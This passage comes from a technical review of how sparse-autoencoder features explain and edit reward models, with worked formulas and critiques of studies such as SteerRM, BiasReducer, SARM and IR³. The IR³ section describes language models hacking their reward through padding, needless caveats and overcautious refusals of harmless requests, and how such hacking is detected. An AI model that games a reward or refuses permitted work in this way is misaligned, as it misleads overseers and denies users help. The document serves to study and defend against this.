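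The accuracy of SparseRM also doesn't show that it selected the right features. It scored 94.4% on a safety dataset, but random directions scored 93.0%. On two other datasets, its advantage over random directions was 2.2 and 2.9 points. A network that received the whole activation did as well as SparseRM or slightly better on all three. Almost any couple of hundred directions evidently contained most of the relevant information. Liu and colleagues found that SparseRM worked better than the whole activation for filtering newly generated training data, but by only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

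### Controlled changes to a response

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a tighter comparison. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses with Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, and then remove the markup without changing the words. For each SAE feature, they averaged its strength over the tokens of each version and took the difference. A feature scores highly if Markdown raises its strength a lot on average and by a similar amount in every pair. This favours general formatting features over narrower ones, such as a feature that responds strongly to code blocks, which many responses don't have.

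They set the ten top-scoring features to zero while the reward model was scoring responses, and tested the result on a benchmark called RM-Bench. In its Easy comparisons the correct response has the better formatting, in the Hard ones the incorrect response does, and in the Normal ones both have the same formatting. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
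|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| QRM | −6.7 | −2.2 | +7.4 | −0.4 |
| URM | −5.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| RewardBench 2, from base Llama | −4.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 | −0.7 |
| RewardBench 2, from instruct Llama | −3.6 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +0.7 |
| Tulu 3 | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| GRM (Gemma-2-2B) | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |

All but the last are based on Llama-3.1-8B. One would expect some loss on Easy comparisons from removing a bias that used to help there. But overall accuracy hardly changed, and most of the bias remained. Across the six Llama models, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank only from about 42 points to 30.

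The remaining bias may lie in layers that Sun and colleagues did not search. They searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32 because their SAEs came from the base language model and reconstructed the reward models' activations badly after layer 9. Most of the formatting features they found were in layers 1 to 3, but there could be others after layer 9.

The intervention removes ten features, but it also replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error. Reconstruction at a single early layer, with no features removed, shifted rewards by roughly 0.7 to 1.1. The main results don't include a reconstruction-only condition, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from removing the ten features.

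The selection also depended on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten Skywork features stayed the same, but the gain on Hard comparisons fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. Still, controlled pairs can reveal errors in automatic labels. GPT-4o-mini described one of the selected features as marking sections that highlight key attributes of items, but the text that activates it shows that it responds to the double asterisks around bold words.

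Sun and colleagues also applied the features found in Skywork-Reward to the other Llama models. In Tulu 3, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and the average fell by 6.5 points. After the edit, Tulu 3 did better when the correct response was the plain one, so the edit had apparently reversed its preference. Two reward models can have the same formatting features but depend on them to very different degrees, and a difference in activations doesn't measure that dependence.

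The same procedure worked in a small test on politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to incorrect responses lowered Skywork-Reward's accuracy on 200 pairs from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

In *BIASREDUCER*, released in September, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose biases in advance, such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use, and gave each its own dimension. They trained an SAE-style network on the difference between the final activations of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The network's feature strengths can be negative because the chosen response may be longer or shorter than the rejected one. During training, they tied the length dimension to differences in word count and to rewrites that made a response longer or shorter. Another part of the training objective absorbs changes common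 to all the rewrites, to keep them out of the named dimensions.

On new data, the named dimensions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the attributes they were meant to represent. For the best-matching dimensions in an ordinary SAE trained on the same pairs, the figure was 0.26. A correlation of 0.55 is still modest, as it accounts for about 30% of the variation.

BiasReducer then changes the reward direction and leaves the rest of the model alone:

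w_r′ = w_r − λ · ( (w_r · c) / (c · c) ) · c

Here c is the covariance between the activation and the attribute's dimension, so it points in the direction activations tend to move as, say, responses get longer. If w_r is (2, 1) and c is (1, 0), setting λ to 1 changes w_r to (0, 1), and the reward no longer depends on movement along c. Combining up to four such edits raised average accuracy over five reward models by 8.3 points on the Hard part of RM-Bench, and by 18.0 and 6.9 points on two other tests of bias. Liu and colleagues limited how much each edit could lower accuracy on ordinary preference data, but the three tests don't measure how the edits affect cases where style and quality agree.

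The choice of c mattered a great deal. When Liu and colleagues used the dimension's decoder vector instead, single edits gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 using the covariance. A likely reason is that an attribute such as length is spread over many features. If the activation is a sum of features, then

c = Σⱼ Cov( zⱼ, z_length ) dⱼ

so c includes the direction of every feature that varies with length, while the decoder vector is only one direction. Riggs had a similar problem with URLs, where ablating a few features left a gap. But the covariance can also be too broad. If longer responses in the training data tend to contain more useful detail, the edit will also reduce the reward for detail.

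### When the contrast is about something else

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues showed in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026) that a clean separation between high-reward and low-reward responses can be misleading. They collected solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They used a thousand solutions with rewards of at least 2 as examples of good reasoning and a thousand with rewards of at most 0.5 as examples of bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

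They used the silhouette score to measure how well the two classes were separated. For each solution, let a be its average distance to the others in its class and b its average distance to the other class. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all solutions. A solution with a = 1 and b = 5 scores 0.8, and an average near 0 means that the classes are mixed together.

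Nagilla and colleagues got a silhouette score of 0.005 for the separation between classes when they used all the features. The score was 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and mapped them with UMAP. The higher score does not establish that they had discovered reasoning features, because they trained the SAE, selected the features and measured the separation on the same solutions.

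Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with a generic SAE from *Llama Scope*, trained on ordinary text. Its silhouette score was 0.012 with all features, and no feature passed the selection threshold. Even its 50 most discriminating features scored only 0.02 after UMAP. So selection and UMAP alone don't produce a score of 0.79 from just any SAE on these activations. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own SAE had fitted the particular dataset. This control doesn't isolate the effect of filtering by reward, because the generic SAE had not been trained on such solutions at all, filtered or unfiltered. That would require an SAE trained in the same way on unfiltered solutions, which they left for future work.

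They also tested whether a classifier could use the text alone, without activations, to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random good solution above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier based on word and phrase counts reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Another reached 0.70 using only each solution's length, whether it closed its reasoning section and whether it put a final answer in a box. The median good solution had 1,211 words and the median bad one 453. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones.

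Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. The evidence that it involves surface differences is strong, but the evidence for completeness in particular is weaker. The 0.70 varied widely between cross-validation runs (±0.20), and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and answer-formatting words. Repeating the SAE analysis on complete solutions only would show how much of the 0.79 depends on completeness, but they didn't do this.

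Completeness may also be a correct explanation of the reward. If finishing an answer itself raises the reward, a feature for finished answers belongs in the explanation, though it would be wrong to call it a reasoning feature. Alternatively, the reward may depend only on correctness, and complete solutions may be correct more often. Both cases produce the same contrast. Changing the feature and measuring the reward can distinguish them, as can cutting off the end of a correct solution and scoring it again.

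This problem affects the other contrast rules to different degrees. SparseRM is especially vulnerable because it reads only the last token, where a finished response may look quite different from one that was cut off. In SAFER, chosen and rejected responses can differ in length and stock refusal phrases as well as in safety. SteerRM is less affected because both versions of a response have the same words and are equally complete. BiasReducer's rewrites partly avoid the problem, but it also learns from natural differences between chosen and rejected responses. Attribution patching estimates a feature's effect on the reward, so a feature that merely accompanies complete answers should score low.

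The text-based controls would be easy to add to SAFER. One could train a word-count classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, use it to rank the pairs, and flip the top 5%. If safety accuracy again fell by 20 points, simple word counts would be enough to find what SAFER found with the 32 features.

| Method | Selection signal | Causal test | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (GPT-J) | Estimated effect on the reward | Ablation of the top 300 features | Features with the same effect can mask each other |
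| Learned feedback patterns | Contrasting texts in a tuned language model | Probes compared with GPT-4's descriptions, which is not causal | Narrow sample of text |
| SAFER | Total strength in chosen and rejected responses, then a GPT-4o rating | One feature strengthened on 40 pairs | Length and refusal phrases |
| SparseRM | How often a feature is on in chosen and rejected responses | None | Random directions work almost as well |
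| SteerRM | Markdown and plain versions of the same text | Ten features set to zero | Reconstruction error removed as well |
| BiasReducer | Named attributes, learned from pairs and rewrites | Edits to the reward direction | Good qualities that vary with the attribute |
| Reward-informed SAE | High-reward and low-reward solutions | None | Completeness and other surface cues |

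## How much reward does each feature contribute?

For an SAE trained on the final activation, the change in reward per unit of a feature's strength, which comparisons of activations leave out, comes straight from the weights. The SAE splits the final activation h into features, a constant b_dec and the reconstruction error e:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b_dec + e

Putting this into r = w_r · h + b gives

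r = Σᵢ zᵢ ( w_r · dᵢ ) + w_r · e + ( w_r · b_dec + b )

A feature's contribution to the reward is its strength multiplied by its reward alignment, which is the dot product w_r · dᵢ. A feature with a strength of 5 and an alignment of −0.3 contributes −1.5. The constants in the last bracket are the same for every response, so they cancel in comparisons between responses.

At this layer, the gradient of the reward is w_r for every response. Attribution patching is therefore exact here, though it is only an estimate elsewhere. Ablating a feature subtracts its contribution from the reward, and the effects of ablating several features add up.

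The sum covers only the last token, because the reward head uses only that token's activations. The URL features in GPT-J are active on slashes and full stops in the middle of a response, so they would not appear in the sum. A last-layer decomposition would list whichever feature encodes, at the end of the text, that a URL appeared earlier. It describes the last step of the computation but doesn't show what in the text led to it.

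Many language models also rescale the final activation to a standard size just before the head. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for analysing reward models, folds this step into w_r in its formulas but keeps it when computing the actual reward. Rescaling can make a feature's share of the reward differ from the fall in reward when that feature is ablated. For example, two perpendicular features might have strengths 3 and 4, with a reward direction of (1, 1) and a rescaling that gives every activation a length of one. The activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the reward is 1.4 and the weaker feature's share is 0.6. Ablating that feature leaves (0, 4), which is rescaled to (0, 1). The reward is then 1.0, a fall of only 0.4, because the rescaling has boosted the other feature. Training the SAE on the rescaled activation avoids this problem.

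### Reward carried by the reconstruction error

The term w_r · e is the part of the reward that isn't attributed to any feature. Ordinary SAE training does little to keep it small, because the loss weights errors in all directions equally. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, an SAE that reproduced everything except the component along w_r would miss only 0.02% of the variation but all of the reward. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but an excellent reconstruction score still doesn't guarantee that the features account for the reward.

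Errors in random directions do little harm, though, because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector's component along w_r is typically about 1/64 of its length. Errors are dangerous when their component along w_r consistently has the same sign on one kind of response.

One can easily measure the error term by applying the reward head to both the original activation and the SAE's reconstruction and taking the difference. If a pair of responses has a reward gap of 2.0 and the features account for 1.2, the errors account for the remaining 0.8. Nadaf writes that a small fraction of the variation in reward stays unexplained even with all the features, but gives no measurement. Sun and colleagues found that reconstruction alone shifted the reward by about a point, which is as large as many of the gaps one would want to explain.

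### Why the formula fails at earlier layers

Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a feature's vector zᵢdᵢ at layer 12 is still part of the sum at the end. If the feature is on at the last token, it contributes zᵢ(w_r · dᵢ) to the reward directly. But later layers also take the feature as input, and it changes the vectors they add. If a feature contributes +0.3 directly and −2.0 through a later layer, its total effect is −1.7, and the reward alignment has the wrong sign. For a feature on an earlier token, the direct contribution is zero and the whole effect passes through later layers, so the gradient of the reward at that token has to replace w_r.

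How much this matters depends on how late in the network the reward forms. Nadaf measured this in Skywork-Reward, the Llama-based reward model that Sun and colleagues also used, by taking the dot product of w_r with the last token's activation after every layer. On pairs testing helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, the gap in this product between the preferred and the rejected response first reached half its final size 90% to 93% of the way through the network on average. So halfway through Skywork-Reward, the activation along w_r typically accounts for less than half of the final gap, and feature alignments at that depth are a poor guide to the reward.

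The figures for ArmoRM, another Llama-based reward model, were lower and varied more, from 64% to 78%. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 qualities and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions instead.

### A reward head that reads features directly

Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by building a reward model around an SAE. Their model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a language model, applies an SAE encoder to the activation there and discards all later layers. A linear head then reads the feature strengths:

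r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Here each wᵢ is a single learned number, and the contributions zᵢwᵢ add up to the reward by construction. The score doesn't use the decoder, so there is no reconstruction error to account for, and nothing after the features can change the signal.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the SAE on 50 million sequences of web text, about a billion tokens, using only the activation at the last token of each sentence. They hoped this activation would represent the meaning of the whole sentence more than that of the last token. They then froze the encoder and trained the lower layers and the head on about 80,000 preference pairs for three epochs, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In this second stage, the model used only the activation at the last token of the whole response.

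The features' meanings can change even when the encoder is frozen, because the layers below it keep learning and can learn to activate a feature whenever doing so improves the score. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the finished model. But nobody checks any longer that the features can reconstruct the activation.

These are some of the results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark used for SAFER:

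| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from Llama-3 8B | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama, 8B) | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM 8B version, SAE trained on all tokens | 4.3 | 71.5 |
| SARM 8B version, random encoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| SARM, from Llama-3 3B, three quarters of the layers | 2.7 | 64.2 |
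| SARM, from Llama-3 3B, half of the layers | 2.0 | 62.5 |

The larger SARM scores 1.8 points higher than Skywork-Reward with little more than half the parameters. Most of the lead comes from one of the six categories, Ties, where SARM scored 79.6 and Skywork-Reward 71.7. SARM was slightly worse on factuality and safety. The results support the claim that a reward model can have a readable head without losing much accuracy, but they don't show that the SAE improves accuracy. Testing that would require training an ordinary linear head on the same half of the same network with the same data, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

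The random encoder has as many parameters as the SAE encoder, and the model built on it still scored higher than ArmoRM. Like the result with random directions in SparseRM, this shows that good accuracy is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

The choice of layer affected the score far more than the SAE's settings did. In the 3B model, the score was 36.2 when activations were read a quarter of the way up and 62.5 when they were read halfway up. Changing the dictionary from 8 to 32 times the width of the activation moved the score by less than 1.5 points, as did changing the number of active features from 48 to 240.

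The head's weights mostly have the signs one would hope for. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.0008, one for ethical considerations +0.0007, and one for harmful advice −0.0009. Each weight is the change in reward per unit of feature strength, so the programming feature would need a strength of 1,250 to add one point. Either the strengths are very large or a typical score is the sum of many small contributions. Zhang and colleagues list the weights but not typical strengths, so one can't tell which.

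To test whether they could control rewards by editing a weight, they multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant and scored the benchmark again. The rewards of chosen responses to safety prompts clearly rose, while those of all other responses hardly changed. The paper shows this in two plots of the reward distribution but doesn't report the size of the shift or the effect on accuracy.

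Multiplying the weight by m changes the reward by (m − 1)wᵢzᵢ, so the direction of the shift is known in advance, and the reward doesn't change where the feature is off. The experiment therefore tests whether the feature is on for the right responses. The test is imprecise because the comparison group mixes rejected responses to safety prompts with everything else in the benchmark. If the edit also raised the rewards of unsafe responses, that effect might not be visible in the larger group.

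SARM's contributions are exact, but the way they divide the credit may not be unique. If two features always have the same strength z, then head weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4 all give a reward of z, so they fit any preference data equally well. A milder form of this seems to occur in SARM, where the programming feature and a feature labelled "general advice" have the same sentence about reusable code among their examples. Both have positive weights, so two entries in the explanation share the credit for that sentence.

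### An SAE trained to preserve the reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, kept the decoder and changed the SAE's training objective instead. Leaving out their method for keeping features in use, the loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ( w_r · h − w_r · ĥ )²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. Because h − ĥ is the reconstruction error e, the extra term is λ( w_r · e )², the square of the reward that the features miss. An error of length one now costs 1 if it is perpendicular to w_r and 1 + λ‖w_r‖² if it lies along it. With λ = 1 and a reward direction of length 3, errors that affect the score cost ten times as much as errors that don't.

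This term directly addresses the problem described above and would be easy to add to any SAE on a final activation. But Beigi and colleagues did not compare SAEs trained with and without it, so its benefit is unmeasured. The term might also affect the angles between features, because an SAE could reproduce the reward by giving many decoder vectors a small component along w_r, which would make those vectors overlap.

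Beigi and colleagues used the SAE to look for reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in the reward to score well without giving better answers. They assumed that an auditor has no access to the reward model and can only sample responses from a language model before and after it was trained on the reward. If training multiplied the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward, then

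R(x, y) = log( p_after(y | x) / p_before(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt x

up to a scale factor. To recover R, they gave a new network one response from the trained model and four from the original model, and taught it to score the trained model's response highest. The unknown constant does no harm, since it cancels between responses to the same prompt.

Across five existing reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 (for ArmoRM) to 0.89. Language models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against those trained on the true rewards, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reconstruction therefore imitates the reward model's behaviour well.

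However, the features belong to the reconstruction, which is a separate network, and two networks can rank responses almost identically through different internal computations. A URL feature in the reconstruction would be evidence that training on the reward model discouraged URLs, but it would not show that the reward model itself has a URL feature, let alone several overlapping ones.

To find the features behind a known kind of hacking, Beigi and colleagues collected examples of it, typically 100 to 500. For each feature they took its average contribution on those examples, H̄ᵢ, and compared it with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its contribution on ordinary responses:

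Hᵢ = ( H̄ᵢ − μᵢ ) / σᵢ

They flagged a feature if H̄ᵢ was positive and the index Hᵢ was above 2. A feature that usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and contributes 0.5 on hacked responses has an index of 3, so it is flagged. One that usually contributes 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1, and contributes 2.5 on hacked responses has an index of 0.5, so it is not flagged, although it adds five times as much reward to those responses. The index is designed this way so that features for ordinary helpfulness don't fill the list.

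But it also hides common biases. If a feature contributes the same amount whenever it is on, and it is on in a fraction p of ordinary responses and in every hacked one, its index is √((1 − p)/p), which exceeds 2 only if p is below 20%. If such a feature is on in half of ordinary responses, its index can be at most 1. The index also misses responses that score well because they avoid a penalty, since the relevant feature is off in those responses.

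In responses with a length bias, the index flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o's labels suggested were about padding, restatement and needless caveats. In overcautious responses, it flagged 19 features related to stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The paper claims precision above 90%, in one place for identifying hacking features and in another for detecting hacked outputs. The reported detection results don't include precision, only an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.78 to 0.84, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Precision could exceed 90% at a strict threshold, but these results don't show that it does.

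Some evidence suggests that the flagged features matter. When Beigi and colleagues trained the language model further with a penalty on these features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at about 90%. The baselines were general remedies such as length penalties, and none penalised features chosen at random or only because they were common, so the experiment doesn't show how much choosing features with the index helped.

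### Do computed contributions predict causal effects?

Nadaf studied this question directly in reward models, but with larger units than SAE features. Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM each have 32 layers, and each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. The final activation is the sum of the 64 sublayer outputs, so the dot product of w_r with each output gives that sublayer's contribution to the reward, by the same algebra as for features. To measure a sublayer's causal effect, Nadaf replaced its output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response and recorded the change in reward.

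The two measures barely agreed. These are the Spearman correlations between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the effects, where 1 would mean that both put the 64 sublayers in the same order:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

The causal test used only three preference pairs per model, one for each correlation in the table. The abstract's figure of about 695 pairs per model refers to the other analyses. Nadaf acknowledges the small sample and treats the individual correlations as rough estimates.

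In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, with 5.60 for the very last one, but their causal effects were close to zero. The first MLP had the largest effect, 30.31, far more than the average reward gap of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. A plausible reason is that the swap produced nonsense, since the first layers encode which words are present and pasting in another response's output there mixes the two texts.

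Nadaf attributes the small effects of late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the loss. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it, and neither can compensate. The small effect may instead come from the procedure. The library replaces the output only at as many tokens as the shorter response has, so if the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original output and a swap in the last MLP cannot change the reward. The MLP may also have contributed about the same amount to both responses, in which case a swap would do little even at the last token.

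So the correlations provide little evidence about how well the formula works near the end of the network. They still matter for features, because the early sublayers show how the two quantities can differ. An early component can have a small dot product with w_r and still determine everything that later layers write along w_r. The same is true of an SAE feature at layer 12. Nadaf lists the experiment on SAE features as future work.

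In another experiment, Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, from pairs of contrasting texts, then added different amounts of each direction to the last token's activation. By default, the library does this at the final layer. In Skywork-Reward, the reward rose almost linearly. Agreement had a cosine of 0.340 with w_r and raised the reward by 1.002 per unit, while hedging had a cosine of 0.245 and raised it by 0.711. For all six concepts, the reward increase per unit was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine. The formula r = w_r · h + b predicts a constant ratio, which reflects the length of w_r. In ArmoRM, whose weights change with the prompt, the ratio varied by a factor of two.

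The confidence and hedging directions both have positive cosines with w_r (0.261 and 0.245), which is puzzling because the two concepts should be opposites. All six concept directions may share a component that accounts for much of their apparent effect on the reward, perhaps one that reflects how the example texts differ.

We have to look outside reward models for a test on SAE features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads from an intermediate layer of Gemma-2-9B whether a statement is true. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by the size of their dot product with the probe's weight vector, which is the formula for reward alignment with the probe in place of w_r. They then ranked the same features by the gradient of the model's own choice between answering "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22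 in common, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. When Tiwari and colleagues used 28 features, choosing them on one half of the statements and ablating them on the other, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. A feature's alignment with the probe is therefore some evidence that it affects the model's answer, but much weaker evidence than one might hope.

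Selecting features by both alignment and activation strength flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% when selecting by alignment alone. This suggests ranking reward features by their contribution on real responses, even where the alignments are only approximate. The analogy between the probe and the reward head is limited because the reward head is part of the model and the probe is not. At the last layer, whatever lies along w_r causes the reward, but at an intermediate layer w_r is little more than a probe.

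### How overlap changes a feature's credit

There is more than one reasonable way to remove a feature, even at the last layer, where contributions are exact. These methods give the same result only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to those of the other features.

Call two URL features A and B. Their directions have length one and a cosine of 0.6. A has a reward alignment of −1.0 and a strength of 3, and B has an alignment of −0.8 and a strength of 2. Leaving out constants, other features and the reconstruction error, the reward is

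r = 3 × (−1.0) + 2 × (−0.8) = −4.6

Zeroing A subtracts 3d_A from the activation. The reward becomes −1.6, a rise of 3.0.

The alternative is to project A's direction out of the activation, so that nothing is left along it. The amount to remove is the dot product of the whole activation with d_A:

d_A · h = 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2

Each unit along d_A contributes −1.0 to the reward, so projecting out d_A raises the reward by 4.2, to −0.4. Of this increase, 1.2 comes from removing part of B, whose vector has a length of 2 and extends 0.6 along d_A for each unit of length.

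We can split B's alignment of −0.8 in the same way. The direction B shares with A contributes 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.6, and the part unique to B contributes the remaining −0.2. Zeroing A leaves B's full contribution of 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6, while projecting out A's direction leaves only 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4.

| Target | Rise in reward from zeroing | Rise in reward from projection |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.0 | 4.2 |
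| B alone | 1.6 | 3.04 |
| Sum of the two | 4.6 | 7.24 |
| A and B together | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The separate projections add up to far more than the whole penalty because each includes the shared part. Zeroing avoids this double counting, but its result depends on how the SAE divides the activation into features. Another SAE might describe the same activation with a single URL feature, and zeroing that feature would raise the reward by the full 4.6. Both 3.0 and 4.2 therefore depend on the SAE as well as the reward model.

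Zeroing a feature suits an itemised explanation, because it shows what the score would be without that feature. Projection suits someone who wants the model to stop using a direction, because it shows how much of the score depends on that direction, whichever features contribute to it. Projection also removes anything else along the direction, including part of the reconstruction error. If the cosine had been −0.6, the two features would have partly cancelled along A's direction, and projecting out that direction would have raised the reward by only 1.8.

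SparseRM uses projections as inputs, so the weights that Liu and colleagues trained on them are not rewards per unit of feature strength.

### When later layers compensate

The effects of zeroing each feature add up correctly in the table because the reward is linear in the final activation. When a feature is ablated in an earlier layer, later layers can compensate. Suppose A and B are at layer 12, and a later layer restores 80% of any missing penalty as long as it can still detect one of them. Ablating A removes 3.0 of the penalty, but the later layer restores 2.4, so the measured effect is 0.6. For B, the measured effect is 1.6 − 1.28 = 0.32. The two single ablations therefore account for 0.92 of the penalty. Ablating both features raises the reward by the full 4.6, because the later layer can no longer detect either one.

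Researchers have seen similar compensation in language models for several years. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments in which removing one attention layer increased the effect of another, but leaves open whether the same happens with features. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of it came from the rescaling before the output, as in the example with strengths 3 and 4, and part came from small groups of neurons.

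"Repair" may be a misleading word. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later components were already opposing the signal before any ablation. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then gradually shifted these neurons' activations towards their values on a statement with the opposite answer. The contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly with the size of the shift. Of these units, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the neurons' signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

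If a later layer compensates linearly for the penalty, each ablation has a smaller effect, but the separate effects still add up to the joint effect. For example, if the layer always cancels a quarter of the penalty, ablating A raises the reward by 2.25, ablating B by 1.2, and ablating both by 3.45. The joint effect can exceed the sum, as in the example with 80%, only if the later layer's response to A depends on B.

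Ahmad and colleagues found a sign of such dependence. In the models with two important neurons, shifting both moved the later units more than shifting either one. At low doses, the effect of shifting both also exceeded the sum of the two separate effects. They attribute the excess to the signal that the other neuron still carries when only one is shifted. The neurons were from a true-or-false task, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment on overlapping SAE features in a reward model. But URL features that are active in the same response and add similar vectors are natural candidates for this dependence, because a later layer that responds to one of them will partly respond to the others too.

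Ablating features together measures their joint effect but doesn't show how to divide it among them. The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages each feature's effect over every order of removal. In the 80% example, removing A raises the reward by 0.6 if A is removed first and by 4.28 if B has already been removed, so A's Shapley value is the average, 2.44. B's is the average of 0.32 and 4.0, or 2.16, and the two add up to the joint effect of 4.6. Computing Shapley values for the five URL features that Riggs ablated as a group would take 32 runs per response. The values still wouldn't account for the part of the reward gap that remained after all five were removed.

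## Do feature directions overlap more than chance predicts?

Riggs called the cosine of 0.1428 between the two repetition features significant for a space of about 4,000 dimensions, but didn't calculate what cosine to expect by chance. Feature directions are spread unevenly through the space, and the expected cosine depends heavily on how uneven they are. If they were spread evenly, the calculation would take only a few lines.

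### Random directions in 4,096 dimensions

The cosine between two unit vectors chosen at random in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.0156, in 4,096 dimensions. To derive this, we can rotate the space until the first vector lies along the first axis, so that the cosine equals the first entry of the second vector. That entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the second vector's d entries add up to 1 and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d and each entry has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

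The distribution is also close to a normal curve, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains why. One can make a random unit vector by drawing every entry from a normal distribution and dividing by the vector's length, which hardly varies in high dimensions. Cosines are much more spread out in low dimensions. In 16 dimensions, the example used in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), the standard deviation is 0.25, so a cosine of 0.14 would be unremarkable.

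The chance figures below were calculated for this report. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1428 is 9.1 standard deviations above zero. For a single pair chosen in advance, that would effectively rule out chance.

But feature 18119 was the fifth-closest of 32,767 other features, and the highest few of that many random similarities are always well above zero. Across random dictionaries, the fifth-highest similarity has a median of 0.057 (3.63 standard deviations) and falls between 0.053 and 0.061 in 95% of them. The observed similarity is 2.5 times the median.

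*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives a limit law for the smallest angle among random directions. For the dictionary's 32,768 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, which form 537 million pairs, the law gives a median cosine of 0.093 for the closest pair. If the directions were random, there would almost certainly be no pair with a cosine as high as 0.1428, but the first repetition feature alone has five neighbours at least that close.

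### How many dimensions the features use

So the directions in this dictionary are not spread randomly across all 4,096 dimensions. One reason could be that the features, related or not, are concentrated in part of the space.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found crowding among the feature directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. When axes were ranked from most to least variance, the directions' variance fell off as a power law, whereas random directions would have roughly equal variance along all axes. The decline was steepest in the middle of the network, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 compared with about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24.

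The participation ratio turns this unevenness into a number of dimensions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal axes, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses the participation ratio to measure how many directions a model's activations occupy. To calculate it, add up the variances along each axis, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared variances. With d axes, the ratio equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when only one of them isn't zero. Four axes with variances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

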